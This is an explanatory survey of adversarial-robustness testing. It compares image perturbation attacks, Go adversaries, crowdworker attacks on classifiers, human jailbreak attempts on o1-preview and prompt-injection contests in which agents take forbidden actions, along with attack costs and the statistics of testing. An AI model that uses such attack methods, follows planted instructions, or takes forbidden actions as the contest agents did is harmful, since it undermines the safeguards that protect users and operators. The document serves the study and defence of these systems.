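GPT-Red, crowdworkers and gradient searches can all find inputs that make a model fail, but they operate under very different constraints.

| Case | Permitted inputs | Access to the model | Who or what searches | Who checks validity | Main unit of cost | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes on image classifiers | A given image, changed by at most ε | White-box | Gradient search | Usually nobody | Steps per image | An error exists very close to this image |
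| Altered images on commercial models | A given image, usually changed by up to 16/255 per pixel value | None or replies only | Gradient search on open models | A judge model | Processor time or queries | The model describes the picture as something else |
| Bird-or-bicycle contest and generated images | Any clear picture of the right class | White-box in most tests | Contestants or an image generator | Panels of people, in the stricter tests | Processor time and human judgments | The model mislabels a picture that people find clear |
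| Unaltered inputs | Existing photographs or new questions | Outputs only | A filtering program or question writers | Researchers and test-takers | Human checking time | The model fails on an input that nobody tampered with |
| Go | Any legal move | Network outputs, with unlimited practice | A trained opponent | The rules of the game | Processor-days | Somebody can beat the program repeatedly |
| Adversarial NLI | Any sentence about a given passage | Label probabilities | Crowdworkers | Two or three other workers | Tries and minutes | The model misjudges this sentence |
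| Redwood's filter | Any text that describes an injury | Exact scores, plus gradients through a tool | Hired contractors | Two or three other contractors | Minutes per failure | The filter accepts at least one injury |
| Public contests | Any text, sometimes only in material the agent reads | Replies and actions | People competing for prizes | Programs, judge models and human experts | Attempts and prize money | An agent takes a forbidden action in a simulated task |
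| People against algorithms | From single-word swaps to free text | From outputs only to white-box | Both | Crowdworkers, programs or judge models | Queries and training compute | A particular defence fails against a particular attacker |

How testers check validity largely determines how much of the search a computer can do. A norm bound lets them skip the check, so a program can attack thousands of images unattended. In Go and in many agent tasks, the attacker has far more freedom, but rules or a program can still determine whether an attack worked, and researchers have trained automated attackers on that signal. Redwood's task had no automatic check, which is the main reason Ziegler and colleagues relied on people. They also tried, without success, to train a language model as the attacker.

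The last column matters for comparing success rates across cases. M-Attack-V2 got GPT-6 Astra to describe 60% of images wrongly, while 0.5% of contest attempts got Claude Opus 4.5 to take a forbidden action. These rates measure different outcomes, so the ratio between them is not meaningful.

### What an attack costs

| Type of cost | Amount | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | About 24 seconds on an RTX 4090 | One M-Attack-V2 image, with fewer crops than in the main tests |
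| Computing time | About 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 | One NatADiff image |
| Computing time | 2,223 V100-days | A program that beats KataGo |
| Queries | Median of 13 to 58, depending on the model | A first success by the search attack on an agent task |
| Queries | Up to 720 | One diffusion attack on an ImageNet classifier |
| Queries | 256,000 | One run of the token search, for a string of 20 tokens |
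| Human time | About 2 to 3 minutes | One confirmed error for Adversarial NLI |
| Human time | 26 minutes with the tool, 44 without | One failure of Redwood's final filter |
| Prize money | $2.77 and $4.63 | One successful attack in the 2025 agent contest and the later indirect prompt injection contest |
| Label checking | 100,000 judgments | Verdicts on 20,000 generated digits |
| Label checking | More than 200,000 labels | Redwood's test on ordinary text |

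Redwood's figure of $8 for 13 minutes implies that finding each failure of the final filter cost about $16 with the tool and $27 without it. VISTA's queries cost at most $0.21 per image, so even against Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it succeeded 70% of the time, query fees were at most about $0.30 per success.

Most of the other figures can't be converted to a common unit. The token search sent its 256,000 queries to open models that the researchers could run themselves, so no company charged for them. Hours on a V100, an RTX 4090 and an H200 aren't comparable because the GPUs work at different speeds. Prize money doesn't account for unpaid hours, and the minutes a person needs for an attack depend on their skill.

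Checking a system's reliability can cost more than attacking it, especially when failures are rare. After more than 200,000 labels, the worst of Redwood's four classifiers had three misses and the best had two. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a highly reliable classifier.

### The first failure and the next one

The average effort per success combines the work of finding a weakness with the much smaller work of using it again. In Go, almost all the effort went into training the attacking program. After that, another win took one more game at 600 visits per move, and Kellin Pelrine could win with the same method without a computer. DarkLLM, which turns instructions into image perturbations, also needs compute-intensive training only once and no new search for each picture.

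Pixel attacks look different, because a program normally runs a fresh search for every image and each failure takes about the same computing time. But a new defence may first need a new attack. Nasr and colleagues report that, for image classifiers, a person studied the defence, then wrote and ran code to attack it. The computing times in the table exclude that person's labour. Nasr and colleagues consider image attacks unusual because simple algorithms worked so well. In computer security more generally, people find most new attacks with the help of tools, except where the problem is a simple search such as guessing passwords.

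Widespread use of the same defence could also make each further model take less work to attack, because a weakness found in one may carry over to the next. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers tend to be sensitive in the same regions of an image, even when their designs differ. Ordinary projected gradient descent transferred between these classifiers about as well as OPS, an attack designed to transfer. Transfer stayed weak when either classifier lacked adversarial training.

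In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), 40 people attacked o1-preview at five settings that controlled how long it reasoned before answering. The attackers did not know which setting they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each setting, and the researchers then tried those prompts on the other four.

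| Reasoning setting | Prompts from other settings that worked | Average attempts per new success | Attempts per success with reused prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 36% | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| 5 (longest) | 19% | 22.6 | 5.3 |

The last column gives the average number of tries needed by someone who drew prompts at random from those that had worked elsewhere. At the shortest setting, for example, it is 1/0.36, or 2.8. Reusing a prompt took about a quarter as many tries as finding a new one at both the shortest and the longest setting, and longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of tries for both. With only 20 new successes per setting, the averages are rough, and the small differences between the middle settings could be due to chance.

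### Does robustness carry over?

If a defence against one attack also protected a model against others, testers could run the attack that needs the fewest resources and skip the rest. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether protection carries over in this way, using 32 attacks of five types. Three types limited the pixel changes by the largest single change (ℓ∞), their overall size (ℓ2) or their sum (ℓ1). A fourth changed the frequency values that JPEG compression stores, and a fifth, "elastic" type warped the picture by shifting its pixels smoothly. The researchers trained networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes to resist each type at several strengths, then attacked every network with every type.

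Training against strong elastic attacks made networks more robust to those attacks but less robust to all four other types. Training against ℓ2 attacks was a better choice. It protected slightly less well than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but better against the rest. The comparison depended on testing a wide range of strengths, because an attack can look harmless if the tester tries only weak versions.

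ImageNet-UA, a benchmark from the same group, measures robustness to "unforeseen" attacks, which the defender did not train on. In Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the researchers added three attacks that draw fog, snow or a patterned texture called Gabor noise over the picture. Each attack A gets its own score:

score(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy of the tested network / Σ best accuracy after training on A

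The benchmark averages a network's scores on six attacks (ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor). Each score compares the network's performance, summed over six attack strengths, with the same sum for reference networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that the two sums are equal.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
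| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training with a limit of 4 tripled the average score against unforeseen attacks, so some robustness carried over. Raising the limit to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the average against unforeseen attacks. Someone who ran only the usual ℓ∞ test would have picked the network that was worse against nearly every other attack. Training on both kinds of pixel attack took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and improved the best average by 0.2 points.

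AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image changes, also raised the average for a ResNet-50, from 13.2 to 23.2, without lowering its clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised the average more, but it usually lowers clean accuracy.

For some pairs of attacks, robustness to one may unavoidably conflict with robustness to the other. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a conflict exists in a simple two-class task where one input feature is especially informative. A classifier that relies on this feature can withstand small changes to every feature, but an attacker can defeat it by moving the informative feature, much as shifting a picture slightly would. A classifier that ignores every place the feature might appear is safe from shifts, but small changes to the remaining features can mislead it. The proof covers only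 this artificial task, so it does not establish how severe the conflict is for photographs.

### Attacks and natural changes

Models also face pictures that differ from their training data without anybody having attacked them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames and pixel attacks. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers measured how far each model exceeded expectations:

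ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically achieve on the changed test. If models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on new photographs, a model that scores 80% and 73% has a ρ of three points.

Robustness to pixel attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with ρ on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. For robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24. The pixel attacks were quite weak, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, but these results are still strong evidence against treating the usual robustness scores as a general measure of reliability.

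However, adversarially trained models did better than expected when a test picked the worst of several nearly identical video frames, by 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. Their lower starting accuracy cancelled out this benefit. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the first collection's frames and 0.7 points less accurate on the second's. But on ImageNet-R, which shows objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than the version without that training.

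Taori and colleagues also found that ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, behaved unlike the other natural tests. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's mistakes can therefore look extremely hard at first but be much easier for slightly better models.

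Training on more data was the only change that helped on several natural tests, but it was expensive and the gains were inconsistent. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) later compared 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, using six kinds of altered or unusual picture, including colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic renditions. Models trained on ten times as much data had an average attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But larger models usually have larger training sets. When the researchers separated the two effects, the reduction was only 0.46 points for ten times as much data, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times the size.

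The same study trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes and rotations, but not masks in new colours. Zimmerli and colleagues ran no gradient attacks and did not adapt their alterations to each model, so the scaling results may not hold against an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

Results from 2026 on vision-language models are similarly mixed. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. CLIP models hardened against pixel attacks scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Ordinary CLIP models did better on both, although the two groups did about equally well on standard ImageNet. Adversarial training may not be the only cause, because further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs also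 lowered a CLIP model's ImageNet-A score in *The Geometry of Robustness*.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which hardened models answered more reliably than the alternatives under both adversarial changes and ordinary corruptions. Corruptions, like the attacks, alter the pixels of an existing picture, so it is easier to explain why robustness to attacks would carry over to them than to pictures of things in unfamiliar settings.

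### Longer reasoning as a general defence

Adversarial training requires the developer to guess what attackers will do. Zaremba and colleagues tried a defence that does not require this guess, giving o1 models more time to reason without training them on the attacks.

| Attack | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Long prompts that demonstrate the wrong behaviour | Success fell towards zero on mathematical tasks |
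| A language model that revises its attack up to 25 times | Success fell on mathematical tasks, with little evidence of a change on requests for harmful help |
| Embeddings computed with white-box access | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but strong versions still worked |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Images altered to fool Google's Bard | Accuracy rose |
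| ImageNet-A photographs | Accuracy generally rose |
| Human attackers | Attempts per success rose from 11.0 to 22.6 |

Longer reasoning helped against a wider variety of attacks than any other defence described here, and it also tends to improve ordinary performance. However, some of the attacks were static, and the altered images were not computed for the model being tested. M-Attack-V2 fooled o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, almost every time.

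The white-box attack replaced some of the model's input with vectors that need not correspond to any real word. Without a limit, these vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the size of ordinary embeddings, and a few of them were enough to succeed nearly every time. The researchers therefore also tested a version with a new form of norm bound, which capped the vectors at the normal size. Ordinary users cannot send a model such input, so this attack is more useful for estimating the worst case than for predicting misuse.

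Requests for harmful help were the main exception, which Zaremba and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. The attacking model often reworded requests to remove the harmful intent, so that a helpful answer did not clearly break the rules. The automatic judge could still count that answer as a successful attack. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule only when it is clear what the rule prohibits.

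Longer reasoning can also give attackers new opportunities. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, although a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning helped smaller open models too, but consistently made them less robust when the intermediate reasoning steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. Extra reasoning may therefore work better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

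### Would a real attacker use small perturbations?

Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues objected to the focus on small perturbations because real attackers usually have easier options. Seven months later, in 2019, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a model that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

Carlini and colleagues' argument follows if the realistic attacker can do everything the perturbation attacker can, because any small perturbation that causes a failure is then also available to the realistic attacker. The attacks on GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash support the argument, because outsiders succeeded with altered images without access to the models' parameters.

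However, S does not always lie inside R. Someone who puts an object in front of a camera cannot set each pixel. An attacker may also be allowed to submit a damaging image but be unable to find one. The original M-Attack, for example, succeeded on only 9% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The argument also gives little help in choosing between models. Nearly all ordinary image classifiers fail under small perturbations, and the ImageNet-UA results show that a model can score better on small perturbations but worse on other tests.

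Gilmer and colleagues' objection is about the attacker's choice of method. If several methods would achieve the same goal, at costs c₁ to c_k, a sensible attacker pays

min(c₁, c₂, …, c_k)

and a defence helps only if it raises this minimum. Suppose that altering a road sign to fool a car costs $500 and knocking it over costs nothing. Raising the first cost to $5,000 protects nobody. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a checkpoint with both a face-recognition camera and a guard. Special glasses might fool the camera, but an attacker would prefer a good disguise that also fools the guard.

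Carlini and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to interfere with self-driving cars. They give two other reasons for studying perturbations, which hold even if nobody carries out the attack: to test worst-case reliability and to compare machines with people.

The evidence therefore supports Carlini and colleagues' claim that failures exist, at least when the attacker controls the image file, and Gilmer and colleagues' claim that these failures reveal little about likely attacks. Perturbations might be worth the trouble for attackers trying to evade image moderation, but even there cropping or re-filming may be easier. Comparing the effort per success of both approaches on the same moderation system would be more informative than either argument.

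### What no successes can show

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tester tries 3,000 inputs and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million inputs without a failure.

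Even if this limit applied to an attacker, someone who made another 3,000 independent tries at a success rate of 0.1% would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 attacks are 300 ideas in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings succeed or fail together, n is 300 and the limit rises to 1%.

A more serious problem is that an attacker does not sample at random. In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the most damaging perturbation raises some inputs and lowers the others in one exact pattern. A tester who chose each direction by tossing a coin would hit that pattern about once in 10^925 tries, while the gradient-sign attack finds it in one step. Similarly, in ImageNet-UA's snow attack, light snowfall optimised by a program exposed more errors than heavy random snowfall.

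The limit can also be far too low for language models. The standard attack failed in all 80 agent tasks against GPT-5 Mini, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on its success rate. Yet Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 75% of the same cases. The limit was a fair estimate for the standard attack on similar tasks, but not for an attacker who could revise the text.

Failed attempts by skilled, adaptive attackers are better evidence, though they apply only to those attackers and that level of effort. Contest participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. If each scenario had received an equal share of the attempts, about 324, the formula would put the success rate in an unbroken scenario below roughly 0.9% per attempt. At 0.9%, a similar attacker would need only about 110 attempts on average to succeed. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but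 the contest had too few attempts to show this.

Failed attacks on one model are easier to interpret when we know whether the same attackers could break another. Participants in that contest succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, so impossible tasks or incompetent attackers cannot explain the 24 failures against Opus. However, Gemini received about 60% more attempts, which may explain part of the difference.
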